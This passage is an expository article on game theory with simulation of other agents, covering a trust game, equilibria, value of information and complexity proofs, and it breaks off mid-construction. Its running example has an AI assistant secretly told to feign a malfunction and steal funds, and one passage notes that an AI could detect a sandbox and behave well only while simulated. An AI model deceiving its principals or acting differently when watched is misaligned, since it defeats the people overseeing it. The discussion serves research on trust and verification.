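# Computational limits on predicting when simulating other agents improves decisions in games

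## The question and the game theory it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on the choices of the others. In its simplest models, two players choose at the same time, and each has to guess what the other will do. But a player who can simulate the other, by running a copy of them or reading the program that makes their decisions, can learn the other's choice before acting. Simulation usually takes resources, such as computing time or money to pay a programmer, so a player who has the option must also decide whether to use it.

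Letting one player simulate the other can help both, because someone who can check on a partner has less reason to turn down a deal. It can also help one player and harm the other, or harm both, for instance when a player whose choices have become predictable prefers not to play. Given a table of payoffs and the amount deducted for simulating, can we calculate in a reasonable time whether simulation makes anyone better off? Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, gave the model its present form and proved that this calculation is hard in general. They had AI agents in mind, since access to a program's source code can make its behaviour predictable, but the mathematics is the same for any kind of player.

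### A payoff table and its equilibria

A two-player *normal-form game* consists of a finite list of actions for each player, P1 and P2, and a payoff to each player for every pair of actions. If P1 takes action a and P2 takes action b, P1 receives u₁(a, b) and P2 receives u₂(a, b).

Kovařík and colleagues use a trust game as their example. Alice (P1) has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and she is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble (P2) manage it. If she trusts Bobble and the assistant cooperates, the arrangement earns $50,000, which she and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the assistant to feign a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. Alice can also walk out, in which case neither side gains or loses anything. The table shows these payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first. The top two rows are the game described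 so far, called the *base game*. The bottom row covers simulation, which is discussed later.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate, at cost c | 25 − c, 25 | −c, 0 |

A *pure strategy* is a single action played with certainty. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action, and payoffs are averages weighted by those probabilities. If Bobble cooperates with probability 0.9, Alice's expected payoff from trusting is 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 100 = 12.5.

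A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the other player is doing. Against a Bobble that cooperates nine times in ten, Alice's best response is to trust, which earns her 12.5 on average, while walking out earns zero. At a cooperation rate of 80 per cent, trusting also earns zero on average, and below that rate she does better by walking out. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

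In every Nash equilibrium of the base game, Alice walks out. If she trusted with any positive probability, Bobble would earn more by defecting, so she would lose 100 whenever she trusted. She has no reason to switch to trusting as long as Bobble would defect with a probability of at least one in five. Both players end with nothing, although another outcome would give each of them 25. That outcome is a *strict Pareto improvement* over the equilibrium, meaning that it gives both players strictly more.

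They don't reach that cell because Bobble cannot bind itself. In a *pure-commitment equilibrium*, P2 first commits openly to one action, anticipating P1's reaction, and P1 then best-responds. If Bobble could commit in this way, it would commit to cooperating, Alice would trust it, and each would get 25. Kovařík and colleagues define a *generalised trust game* as one in which every pure-commitment equilibrium is a strict Pareto improvement over every Nash equilibrium. Alice's problem with Bobble is a small example.

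In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, P2 can commit to a mixed strategy, and P1 sees only its probabilities. In the trust game, this changes who gets the money. Suppose Bobble commits to cooperating 80 per cent of the time. Alice is then indifferent between trusting and walking out, and under the usual convention that she breaks ties in the committing player's favour, she trusts. Bobble earns 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 150 = 50. Alice's expected payoff is zero, the same as if she had walked out, so the Stackelberg equilibrium is not a strict Pareto improvement. Alice faces the same problem when a simulation reveals only P2's probabilities.

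### Adding the option to simulate

Take any base game G and a *simulation cost* c. The *simulation game* is G with one extra action for P1, written S. For every action b of P2, the payoffs from S are

u₁(S, b) = maxₐ u₁(a, b) − c

u₂(S, b) = u₂(a\*, b), where a\* is P1's best response to b.

In words, P1 pays c, learns b and plays the best reply to it, while P2 gets the payoff that results from that reply. P1 is the *simulator* and P2 the *simulated player*. This gives the bottom row of the table. If Alice finds that the assistant will cooperate, she trusts it and nets 25 − c. If she finds that it will defect, she walks out and loses only the fee.

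A single row, S, represents everything that happens after P1 chooses to simulate. The simulation game is therefore an ordinary normal-form game with one more row than the base game, and all the definitions above still apply. A *simulation equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game in which P1 plays S with positive probability.

P1 may have several equally good replies to b, and P2's payoff may depend heavily on which one P1 picks. Kovařík and colleagues fix a tie-breaking rule in advance and show that letting P1 choose among rules adds no equilibria that some fixed rule doesn't already produce. A follow-up, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025), breaks ties in P2's favour. This problem does not arise in games with *generic payoffs*, meaning payoffs without coincidental ties. Payoffs drawn at random from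 a continuous distribution are generic with probability 1.

The definition makes strong assumptions, including that simulation is accurate. In the 2023 model, P1 learns the exact action P2 will take, even if P2 chooses it by tossing a coin. This is *pure-strategy simulation*. In the 2025 model, which uses *mixed-strategy simulation*, P1 learns only the probabilities of P2's actions.

Simulation is also one-sided, since P1 can simulate P2 but P2 cannot simulate P1. In the related theory of program equilibrium, by contrast, each player submits a program and the programs can read one another, usually at no cost. Here P1 pays c for every simulation, whatever the result. Neither player controls c in the model, although Kovařík and colleagues point out that P2 would have some influence over it in practice. For example, a company could make its system easy to analyse to gain trust, or obfuscate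 it to hide something. They doubt that P2 could reduce the cost to zero or below by paying P1 to simulate, since P1 would be tempted to do a sloppy job and keep the leftover money.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that P1 always best-responds after simulating. This rules out threats that P1 would regret carrying out, such as walking away from a profitable deal to punish the other player. They concede that the assumption limits where their results apply.

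The most delicate assumption is that P2 cannot react to being simulated. P2 chooses a strategy without knowing whether P1 is simulating it, and P1 sees the action that P2 actually takes. In Stackelberg commitment, by contrast, the committing player knows that the other is watching. If an assistant could recognise Alice's sandbox, it would behave well inside it and defect afterwards, and Alice's fee would be wasted. The 2023 paper lists this danger among its limitations and predicts that it will grow as AI agents become more capable. It also lists a cruder danger, that Bobble might hand over fake source code or change the code after sharing it. Bobble must also be willing to share the code, which puts its trade secrets at some risk.

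Real simulation will rarely meet all these conditions, but the idealisation is useful for studying computational difficulty. If predicting the effect of a perfect simulation is hard, the difficulty cannot come from noise or deception.

### What it means for simulation to help

With a simulation cost of 7, the trust game has a simulation equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time, while Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts without simulating. Alice's expected payoff is 16.25 and Bobble's is 25. Both get zero in the base game, so the option to simulate helps both players.

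But the old outcome is still an equilibrium. If Alice is certain that Bobble will defect, simulating him would lower her payoff by 7 and only confirm what she already believes, so she walks out, and Bobble has no reason to change. The simulation game therefore has both a good equilibrium and a bad one, and whether "simulation helps" is true depends on how one reads it.

Part of the ambiguity is about who gains. In the preprint of the follow-up, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) distinguished five versions of the question. A new equilibrium may be better

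- for both players, which is the strict Pareto improvement;
- for the simulator;
- for the simulated player;
- for total welfare, on any measure that rises whenever a player's payoff rises, such as u₁ + u₂;
- for the worse-off player, as measured by min{u₁, u₂}.

A change that benefits both players is also an improvement by the other four criteria, but otherwise the five criteria can conflict. Moving from payoffs of (10, 10) to (30, 5) raises the total and P1's payoff, but lowers P2's payoff and the lower of the two payoffs. Moving from (10, 2) to (7, 4) raises the lower payoff but reduces the total.

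Then there is the matter of what the new equilibrium has to beat. A base game often has several Nash equilibria, and the standard in this literature is that the new one must beat them all. Writing NE(G) for the set of Nash equilibria of G, and G_sim for the simulation game, simulation helps both players if

there is some π in NE(G_sim) such that, for every ρ in NE(G), u₁(π) > u₁(ρ) and u₂(π) > u₂(ρ).

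In the 2025 paper, the claim that simulation introduces Pareto-improving equilibria requires slightly more. Such a π must exist at every positive cost below some threshold, so that the benefit does not depend on one particular cost. The 2023 hardness theorem uses a weaker comparison at a given cost, in which π must be new and give each player at least as much as every ρ.

Simulation counts as an improvement here only if it leads to a better outcome than the players could have reached by settling on a better equilibrium of the original game. For example, two friends who want to meet at one of several cafés may well miss each other, and simulation could prevent that. This would not count as an improvement, because meeting at any one of the cafés is already an equilibrium without simulation.

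The condition is weak in another respect, since it requires only that "there is some π". The hardness theorems concern this existential version, not the stronger claim that every equilibrium of the simulation game is better, which already fails for Alice and Bobble. Kovařík and colleagues warn in the preprint that simulation can introduce a better equilibrium and also new ones that are worse than some, or even all, of the old. They mostly leave aside equilibrium selection, the problem of predicting which equilibrium the players will reach. A "yes" therefore means that simulation makes a better outcome possible. Someone deciding whether to permit simulation would also want to know how likely the players are to reach that outcome.

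### NP, co-NP and reductions

Complexity theory counts a method as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, here the payoff table. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient method. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. The question "Does this game have a Nash equilibrium that gives both players at least 10?" is in NP. The proof is the equilibrium itself, which a computer can check by confirming that both players get at least 10 and that neither could do better by switching actions. Finding such an equilibrium may be much harder, because the number of combinations of actions a player might mix over doubles with each action added. co-NP is the class in which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. The question "Does every Nash equilibrium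 give P1 at most 10?" is in co-NP, because a single equilibrium that gives P1 more than 10 proves the answer is "no".

A *reduction* is an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, so an efficient method for solving it would solve every problem in NP efficiently. *Co-NP-hard* is defined the same way for co-NP. To show that a question about games is hard, one takes a problem already known to be hard and translates each instance of it into a game, so that answering the question about the game also answers the original instance.

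NP-hardness rules out an efficient method only if P and NP differ, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still called this a conjecture in November 2026, a day after the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue. NP-hardness also describes only the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard even when most of the instances people care about are easy.

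### Where the question arose

Economists had earlier studied much the same set-up as a game between a leader and a follower. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) considers a follower who sees the leader's move only after paying a fee. It finds that in pure-strategy equilibria the power to commit is worth nothing to the leader, however small the fee. A follower who is already certain of the leader's move gains nothing by paying to see it, and a leader whom nobody watches has no reason to keep to the commitment. Morgan and Vardy (2013) likewise found that in many standard models of competition between firms, a small observation cost leaves equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could not see the leader's move.

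A small fee for observation destroys the value of commitment in some games but preserves much of it in others, depending on the payoffs. In the trust game, the simulation equilibrium survives because both players randomise, and Bobble defects just often enough to make Alice's fee worth paying.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether the ability to simulate an AI agent would establish trust in equilibrium, whether it would foster cooperation in general or sometimes backfire, and whether anyone could compute the equilibria of such games. Their paper appeared at IJCAI, a large AI conference, and in the acknowledgements they thank an anonymous reviewer for questions about how difficult it is to determine whether simulation is useful. They prove that this problem is co-NP-hard. They took this to mean that no simple test would work for all games, but noted that one could still look for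 particular classes of games in which simulation reliably helps or harms.

Kovařík and Conitzer drew the same conclusion more firmly in the follow-up, written with Nathaniel Sauerberg and Lewis Hammond and presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in 2025. When simulation reveals only probabilities, all five versions of the question are NP-hard. Kovařík and colleagues therefore did not expect to find a simple description of how simulation affects games in general. They studied specific classes of games instead.

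## How a paid option to simulate changes equilibrium play

When simulation costs 7 in the trust game (in thousands of dollars, like all the payoffs), there is no equilibrium in which Alice always simulates and Bobble therefore always cooperates. If Bobble is sure to cooperate, Alice learns nothing new by simulating, and she can save 7 by trusting blindly. If she always trusts blindly, Bobble gains by defecting, and if Bobble always defects, she walks out.

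In any equilibrium where Alice pays to simulate, Bobble must defect some of the time, or she would gain nothing from the fee. Alice must sometimes trust without simulating, or Bobble would never risk defecting. Both players therefore randomise, and a player will randomise only between actions with the same expected payoff. These two indifference conditions, one for each player, determine the equilibrium.

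### Solving the trust game

Let q be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice's expected payoffs are

trust: 25(1 − q) − 100q

simulate: 25(1 − q) − 7

The first term is the same in both lines because Alice trusts a cooperative assistant either way. If she trusts blindly, she loses 100q on average, while simulating always costs her 7. The two options are equally good when 100q = 7, so q = 7/100.

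Suppose Alice simulates with probability p and otherwise trusts blindly. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not she simulates. It earns 150 by defecting if she trusts blindly, and nothing if she simulates, because she then walks out. Bobble is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when 25 = 150(1 − p), so p = 5/6.

Alice's expected payoff is then 16.25, and Bobble's is 25. Alice has no better alternative, since walking out would give her zero. The deal goes through honestly in 93 per cent of plays. Alice catches most of the defections, but about once in 86 plays she blindly trusts Bobble and is robbed. On average she earns 23.25 from honest deals, loses 1.17 to theft and pays 5.83 in fees. Bobble gains an average of 1.75 from theft, which exactly offsets what it loses by not cooperating in the other 7 per cent of plays.

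Alice benefits from simulation only because the risk of being simulated keeps Bobble's defection rate low. If Bobble kept defecting only 7 per cent of the time, she could stop simulating and still get 16.25. She would do even better if a rule forced her to simulate slightly more than five times in six. Bobble would then always cooperate, and she would get about 25 − (5/6) × 7, or 19.2. Without such a rule, she would stop simulating as soon as Bobble always cooperated.

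At any other positive cost c, the same calculation gives q = c/100 and p = 5/6, and Alice's payoff is 25 − 1.25c. This falls to zero at c = 20, and above that she would rather walk out. Mixing simulation with walking out would not give an equilibrium either, because if she never trusted blindly, Bobble would gain nothing by defecting and would cooperate, which would leave her no reason to simulate. The simulation equilibrium therefore exists only up to a cost of 20.

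The walk-out equilibrium still exists, but under a stricter condition. In the base game, Alice is willing to walk out if Bobble defects at least 20 per cent of the time. When she can simulate for 7, walking out must also be at least as good as simulating. Simulating earns her 25(1 − q) − 7, where q is Bobble's defection rate, so Bobble must defect at least 72 per cent of the time.

### The value of information

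At defection rates of 7 and 72 per cent, a simulation is worth exactly its price of 7. To measure this worth in any game, Kovařík and colleagues define the *value of information of simulation* for a strategy π₂ of the simulated player as

VoI(π₂) = Σ_b π₂(b) maxₐ u₁(a, b) − maxₐ u₁(a, π₂)

The first term is P1's average payoff from learning P2's action b before choosing a reply. The second is the most P1 can earn knowing only the probabilities. The difference is never negative, since P1 could always ignore the extra information. In the trust game it comes to

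VoI = 100q if q ≤ 1/5

VoI = 25(1 − q) if q ≥ 1/5

When Bobble usually cooperates, simulation protects Alice from theft. When Bobble usually defects, she would otherwise walk out, so simulation helps by revealing the occasional honest deal. At q = 0 and q = 1, she has nothing to learn, so the simulation's value to her is zero. Its value peaks at 20 when q = 1/5, where Alice is indifferent between trusting and walking out.

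For any game, the definition gives

payoff from simulating = best payoff without simulating + VoI(π₂) − c

If the value of information, VoI(π₂), is below c, P1 never simulates. If it is above c, simulating is better than every other action, so P1 always simulates. P1 can therefore simulate with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 only if P2 randomises in a way that makes VoI(π₂) = c.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. At a defection rate of 72 per cent, Alice is indifferent between simulating and walking out. But if she simulated some of the time, Bobble would switch to cooperating, because it would earn 25 whenever she simulated and lose nothing whenever she walked out. An equilibrium with that defection rate therefore requires Alice to walk out every time.

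In some equilibria P1 pays to simulate every time, but this requires a tie in P2's payoffs. Suppose two friends would be equally happy to meet at either of two cafés, and meeting is worth 1 to each of them. If P1 always simulates, P2 can choose a café by tossing a coin. Without simulating, P1 would find P2 only half the time, so P1 is willing to pay up to 1/2 for each simulation. With generic payoffs, P2 has a single best action against a P1 who always simulates, so P2 would play it with certainty and P1 would have no reason to pay.

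### Negative and prohibitive costs

The effect of simulation is easy to predict at the extremes of c. If c is negative, P1 gets paid to simulate. Simulating also lets P1 best-respond to whatever P2 does, so P1 always simulates. P2 knows this and chooses the action that is best for P2 given P1's reply, which produces a pure-commitment equilibrium of the base game. In the trust game, Bobble cooperates and the walk-out equilibria disappear.

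When simulation is free and Bobble always cooperates, Alice gains nothing by simulating, and in equilibrium she can simulate with any probability from 5/6 to 1. One walk-out equilibrium also remains, in which Bobble always defects and Alice doesn't simulate because she would learn nothing. But if there is any chance that Bobble will cooperate by mistake, she should simulate. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if it is robust to very small probabilities of such mistakes. Kovařík and colleagues show that when simulation is free, P1 always simulates in every trembling-hand-perfect equilibrium, unless P1 has one action that is a best response to everything P2 might do.

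With a fee of 7, the walk-out equilibrium in which Bobble always defects is more robust. Alice would pay to simulate only if she thought Bobble was more than 28 per cent likely to cooperate, so a rare mistake would not lead her to pay.

Kovařík and colleagues give a simple upper bound on the cost c at which P1 would simulate. Let v be the highest expected payoff that P1 can guarantee whatever P2 does. If c is greater than P1's highest payoff in the table minus v, simulating leaves P1 with less than v even in the best case. P1 then never simulates, and the equilibria are those of the base game. In the trust game, Alice's highest payoff is 25 and she can guarantee zero by walking out, so the bound is 25.

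This is higher than it needs to be, since Alice already stops simulating when the cost c is above 20. If she trusts with probability 1/5 and otherwise walks out, she averages 5 when Bobble cooperates and −20 when it defects. Simulating gives her 25 − c or −c instead, and both are worse when c is above 20. Trusting with probability 1/5 is then better than simulating, whatever she believes about Bobble.

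### What changes between breakpoints

Kovařík and colleagues prove that every simulation game has a finite list of simulation costs, 0 = e₀ < e₁ < … < eₖ, called *breakpoints*, between which equilibria can change linearly. Given any equilibrium at a cost strictly between two neighbouring breakpoints, P1's strategy can stay the same as the cost c varies between them, while P2's probabilities change linearly with c. The two strategies remain an equilibrium throughout.

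As in the trust game, the reason is that each player's equilibrium mix has to keep the other player indifferent. P2's payoffs do not depend on c, so the P1 mix that keeps P2 indifferent doesn't change with c. P1's payoff from simulating falls one for one with c, so P2 has to adjust its probabilities in proportion to the change in c to keep P1 indifferent. This can continue until one of P2's probabilities reaches zero or an unused action becomes as good as the ones in use. The players can mix over only finitely many combinations of actions, so such changes happen at finitely many values of c.

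The breakpoints of the trust game are 0 and 20. The table gives all the equilibria, with Alice's payoff first.

| Cost | Equilibria with simulation | Walk-out equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| c < 0 | Alice always simulates, Bobble always cooperates; payoffs 25 − c and 25 | none |
| c = 0 | Alice simulates with probability 5/6 or more and otherwise trusts, Bobble always cooperates; payoffs 25 and 25 | Bobble always defects |
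| 0 < c < 20 | Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts, Bobble defects with probability c/100; payoffs 25 − 1.25c and 25 | Bobble defects with probability 1 − c/25 or more |
| c = 20 | Alice simulates five times as often as she trusts and may also walk out, Bobble defects with probability 1/5; payoffs 0 and up to 25 | Bobble defects with probability 1/5 or more |
| c > 20 | none | Bobble defects with probability 1/5 or more |

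At c = 20, walking out becomes as good for Alice as her other two actions. She can walk out with any probability while keeping the ratio of simulating to trusting the same, so Bobble's payoff at that cost can lie anywhere between 0 and 25. Breakpoints often have extra equilibria of this kind.

Lowering the cost of simulation does not necessarily make Alice simulate more often. In the simulation equilibrium, she simulates five times in six whether it costs her $19,000 or $19, but Bobble defects 19 per cent of the time at the higher price and about once in 5,000 plays at the lower one. Alice's simulation rate depends on how tempted Bobble is to steal. If a successful theft were worth 300 to Bobble rather than 150, she would have to simulate with probability 11/12. The rate can still jump at a breakpoint, for example from zero, when simulation is not worthwhile at a cost of 21, to five times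 in six at a cost of 19.

P2's payoff also stays constant between breakpoints, because P1's strategy does not change and neither does the most P2 can earn against it. In the trust game, Alice gets the whole benefit of a lower cost. Each reduction of 1 raises her payoff by 1.25, since she pays less in fees and meets fewer defections. Bobble benefits from bringing the cost below 20, for example by making its code easier to analyse, but gains nothing from further cuts once the players are in the simulation equilibrium. It might still want them if it feared Alice would walk out. At a cost of 19, Alice is willing to walk out if Bobble defects at least 24 per cent of the time, but at a cost of 1 the threshold is 96 per cent.

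### When the old equilibria survive

The simulation game adds only one option, which is for P1 to simulate, so an equilibrium of the base game is still an equilibrium if P1 has no reason to switch to simulating. Kovařík and colleagues show that this holds exactly when c is at least VoI(π₂), the value of information at P2's equilibrium strategy π₂.

If P2 plays a single action with certainty in the old equilibrium, the value of simulating P2 is zero, so the old equilibrium remains an equilibrium at every non-negative simulation cost. A paid option to simulate therefore cannot remove a bad equilibrium of this kind and can at most add a better one.

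Equilibria in which P2 randomises may disappear when the simulation cost c is low and return as it rises. Suppose the two friends can choose between two cafés, and meeting is worth 3 to P1 at the first and 6 at the second. Both going to the first café is an equilibrium at any non-negative cost, and so is both going to the second. In a third, mixed equilibrium, P2 goes to the first café with probability 2/3. P1 then expects 2 from either café, but would average 4 by learning P2's choice in advance. The information is worth 2, so this equilibrium exists in the simulation game only if c ≥ 2.

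With more cafés, the friends can mix over any subset of them, and each subset of two or more generally has a different value of information. The number of breakpoints therefore roughly doubles with each café added, so the list of breakpoints, though finite, can be far too long to check one by one.

Kovařík and colleagues add that VoI(π₂) is always a breakpoint. This is true for isolated equilibria, such as those in the café game, but not for every game. The walk-out equilibria of the trust game form a continuous range, with values of information from 0 to 20, and a finite list of breakpoints cannot include all of these values.

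### Paid and noisy observation in economics

The leader-follower games that economists studied earlier show the same pattern. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives a small example in which two firms choose how much to produce. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower: medium output | Follower: low output |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: medium output | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
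| Leader: high output | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the follower cannot see the leader's move, medium output is better for the leader whatever the follower does, and both firms get 6. If the follower sees the move for free, the leader chooses high output and the follower cuts back to low. The leader then gets 7, so the power to commit is worth 1 to it.

In Vardy's model of paid observation, the follower decides whether to pay after the leader has moved, but Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that the follower could equally decide at the start, provided the leader doesn't find out. The model is therefore a simulation game in which the leader is the simulated player. Vardy found that the value of commitment disappears in the pure-strategy equilibria, but that a mixed equilibrium preserves it in full if the fee is low enough.

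Both results appear in the example. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, both firms choose medium output and the follower doesn't pay to look. But for any fee c up to 2/3, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader chooses high output with probability 1 − c/2. The follower pays to look with probability 3/4 and chooses low output when it doesn't look. The leader gets 7, as much as if the follower could see the move for free. As in the trust game, the fee affects how often the simulated player deviates but not how often the other player looks. In a third equilibrium, the follower also looks some of the time, but the leader gets only 6.

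The leader has to randomise because the follower can choose not to look. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a version in which chance decides whether the follower sees the move. If the follower sees it with probability at least 3/4, the leader always chooses high output. Similarly, Bobble would always cooperate if a rule fixed Alice's rate of simulation high enough.

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) had earlier studied noise instead of a fee. In its model, the follower sees a signal of the leader's move that is sometimes wrong, and any signal can follow any move. Bagwell proved that the pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the game in which the follower sees nothing, so even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage in these equilibria. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do and treats any conflicting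 signal as an error. Deviating would therefore not change the follower's response, so the leader plays as if the follower saw nothing.

This result also depends on the restriction to pure strategies. Bagwell found a mixed equilibrium in a two-by-two example that restores the advantage when noise is low. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that his noisy game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome if the noise is small. In the example above, if the signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time, there is an equilibrium in which the leader chooses high output more than 99 per cent of the time and gets about 6.98.

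Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer connect these results through the value of information, which is zero for a follower who is certain of the leader's move. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic, because people nearly always have some doubt about another person's rationality, preferences or beliefs. If that doubt could affect the follower's choice, the information has positive value, and commitment can too. This is persuasive for free, noisy signals, but when looking costs money, the information has to be worth at least the fee. If the fee is 7 and Alice thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Bobble will cooperate, the information is worth only 2.5 to her, and she still walks out.

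The need for randomisation also explains why Morgan and Vardy found that commitment has no value in many models of competition between firms. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that certain regularity conditions rule out mixed equilibria in models where firms choose quantities or prices on a continuous scale. The leader's move is then predictable, so the follower never pays to see it. Morgan and Vardy also show that the value of commitment returns if players are not fully rational. For example, if players usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes, the follower can learn something by observing the leader's move.

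Economists have disagreed about which equilibrium players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one close to the Stackelberg outcome. *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2001) instead applies a wide variety of learning and evolutionary processes, in which players adjust their behaviour over time, to Bagwell's example. Almost all of these processes allow play to settle on the outcome where the leader has no advantage.

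Commitment has fared better in experiments than in theory. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, varying the quality of the signal, and found no support for his prediction among experienced players. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that when the noise was low, followers tended to believe the signal and leaders took advantage of this. They also describe a 2004 experiment in which Morgan and Vardy charged followers to observe the leader's move. Leaders kept the benefit of commitment when the charge was low and lost it when the charge was high. We would expect this if people tend to reach the mixed equilibrium when it exists, though the subjects were playing simple market games rather than deciding whether to trust someone.

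## Why no efficient general test for the benefit of simulation is expected

A general test for the benefit of simulation would take any payoff table and simulation cost, and determine whether the simulation game has an equilibrium that is better than every equilibrium of the base game. A correct "yes" requires that a good equilibrium exists with simulation and that none at least as good exists without it. The hardness proofs use the second requirement by constructing games in which the outcome with simulation is easy to work out, but the base game has an equally good equilibrium only if a hard computational problem has a solution.

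### Equilibria that pay at least a given amount

Both proofs build on older results about ordinary games. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium with certain desirable properties. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, derived most of these results, and several new ones, from a single reduction.

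Conitzer and Sandholm's reduction starts from *satisfiability*, a standard NP-hard problem. The input is a logical formula made up of clauses, such as "x or y" and "not-x or y", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. They turn the formula into a game in which both players have the same actions. A player can name a *literal*, which is a claim that a particular variable is true or false. A player can also challenge a variable or a clause, or opt out. The payoffs are as follows.

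- If the players name literals that do not contradict each other, each gets 1. If the literals contradict each other, each gets −2.
- A challenge to a variable pays 2 − n if the other player names a literal about that variable, and 2 if the literal is about another variable. A challenge to a clause pays 2 − n if the literal appears in that clause, and 2 if it doesn't. The player who named the literal gets −2.
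- If both players challenge, each gets −2.
- Opting out pays 1 against any other action, and the other player gets −2. If both opt out, each gets zero.

Suppose one player names literals at random, and a given challenge catches them with probability q. The challenger's average payoff is then 2(1 − q) + (2 − n)q = 2 − nq, which is more than 1 exactly when q is below 1/n. To get 1 each in equilibrium, the players must therefore name every variable equally often, since challenging a variable named less often would give more than 1. They must also agree on whether each variable is true or false, and every clause must contain at least one literal they name, since challenging a clause without one would give 2. The named literals then form a satisfying assignment. Each satisfying assignment gives an equilibrium in which both players get 1, and in the only other equilibrium both opt out and get 0.

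With the two clauses above, if both players name "x is true" and "y is false" half the time each, challenging "not-x or y" gives a payoff of 2 because neither literal appears in that clause, so this is not an equilibrium. If they instead name "x is true" and "y is true" half the time each, the same challenge gives a payoff of 1, and neither player can gain by deviating.

Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that gives P1 a payoff of at least 1 is therefore as hard as satisfiability. Roughly estimating the best equilibrium payoff would be equally hard, because the estimate would have to distinguish 1 from 0. Conitzer and Sandholm also show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium.

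### The 2023 proof: a vote on whether to play

Kovařík and colleagues begin their 2023 proof with an arbitrary game G and a number t. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium of G gives P1 a payoff above t. Let M be P2's highest payoff in G. The proof places G inside a larger game, in which the players vote simultaneously on whether to play G. A "very low" payoff is one lower than anything else that player could get.

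| | P2 votes for G | P2 votes against G |
|---|---|---|
| P1 votes for G | they play G | very low, very low |
| P1 votes against G | very low, M + 2 | t + c, M + 1 |

Without simulation, P2 always does better by voting for G. If P1 also votes for it, P2 avoids the very low payoff, and if P1 votes against it, P2 gets M + 2 rather than M + 1. P1 then has to vote for G too. The larger game therefore has the same equilibria as G, with the same payoffs.

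With simulation, both players vote against G. Suppose first that c is negative, so that P1 always simulates. If P2 votes against G, P1 sees this and does the same, so P2 gets M + 1, whereas voting for G would give P2 at most M. P1 receives t + c, minus c for simulating, which leaves t. With simulation, P1 therefore gets t and P2 gets M + 1, whatever equilibria G has.

P2 gains from this in every case. P1 does at least as well as in every base equilibrium exactly when no equilibrium of G gives P1 more than t. Simulation therefore helps exactly when no such equilibrium exists. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so deciding whether simulation helps is co-NP-hard.

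When simulation is free or has a positive cost c, P1 needs another reason to simulate every time. Kovařík and colleagues add a round of rock-paper-scissors alongside the vote. P1 wins or loses c + 1 on this round, while P2 wins or loses 1/2. Without simulation, both players choose their moves at random and average zero. If P1 simulates, it always wins the round, gaining c + 1 at a cost of c, so P1 simulates in every equilibrium. Kovařík and colleagues also change P1's payoff to t − 1 when both players vote against G. P1 then gets (t − 1) + (c + 1) − c = t, and P2 gets M + 1/2, which is still more than P2 could get in G.

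For example, let G be the game built from a logical formula, with c = 1 and t = 1/2. The highest payoff in that game is 2, so with simulation P1 gets 0.5 and P2 gets 2.5. Both do better than in the equilibrium where they opt out of G and get nothing. But if some assignment satisfies the formula, the base game also has an equilibrium that pays each player 1, and simulation no longer benefits P1. A test for whether simulation helps both players would therefore also determine whether the formula can be satisfied.

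The theorem uses a non-strict comparison, but the same construction works for strict improvement because it is equally hard to decide whether an equilibrium gives P1 a utility of at least t.

### The 2025 proof: a game on a graph

In the rock-paper-scissors round, P1 has a reason to simulate only if simulation reveals P2's exact move. If it revealed only the probabilities, P2 could play each move a third of the time and P1 would gain nothing from simulating. Kovařík and colleagues therefore needed a different proof for mixed-strategy simulation, so they adapted an earlier construction by Nathaniel Sauerberg and Caspar Oesterheld that starts from a problem about graphs.

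A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. In a bipartite graph, the vertices form two groups, A and B, and every edge joins a vertex in A to one in B. A *complete bipartite subgraph* with k vertices a side consists of k vertices from A and k from B, with each of the k in A joined to each of the k in B. Given a bipartite graph and a number k, deciding whether the graph contains such a subgraph is NP-hard.

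In the corresponding game, each player picks any vertex or opts out. Group A belongs to P1 and group B to P2.

- If each player picks a vertex from their own group, both get 1 if an edge joins the two vertices and zero if not.
- If both pick the same vertex, the player whose group it belongs to loses k and the other player gains k.
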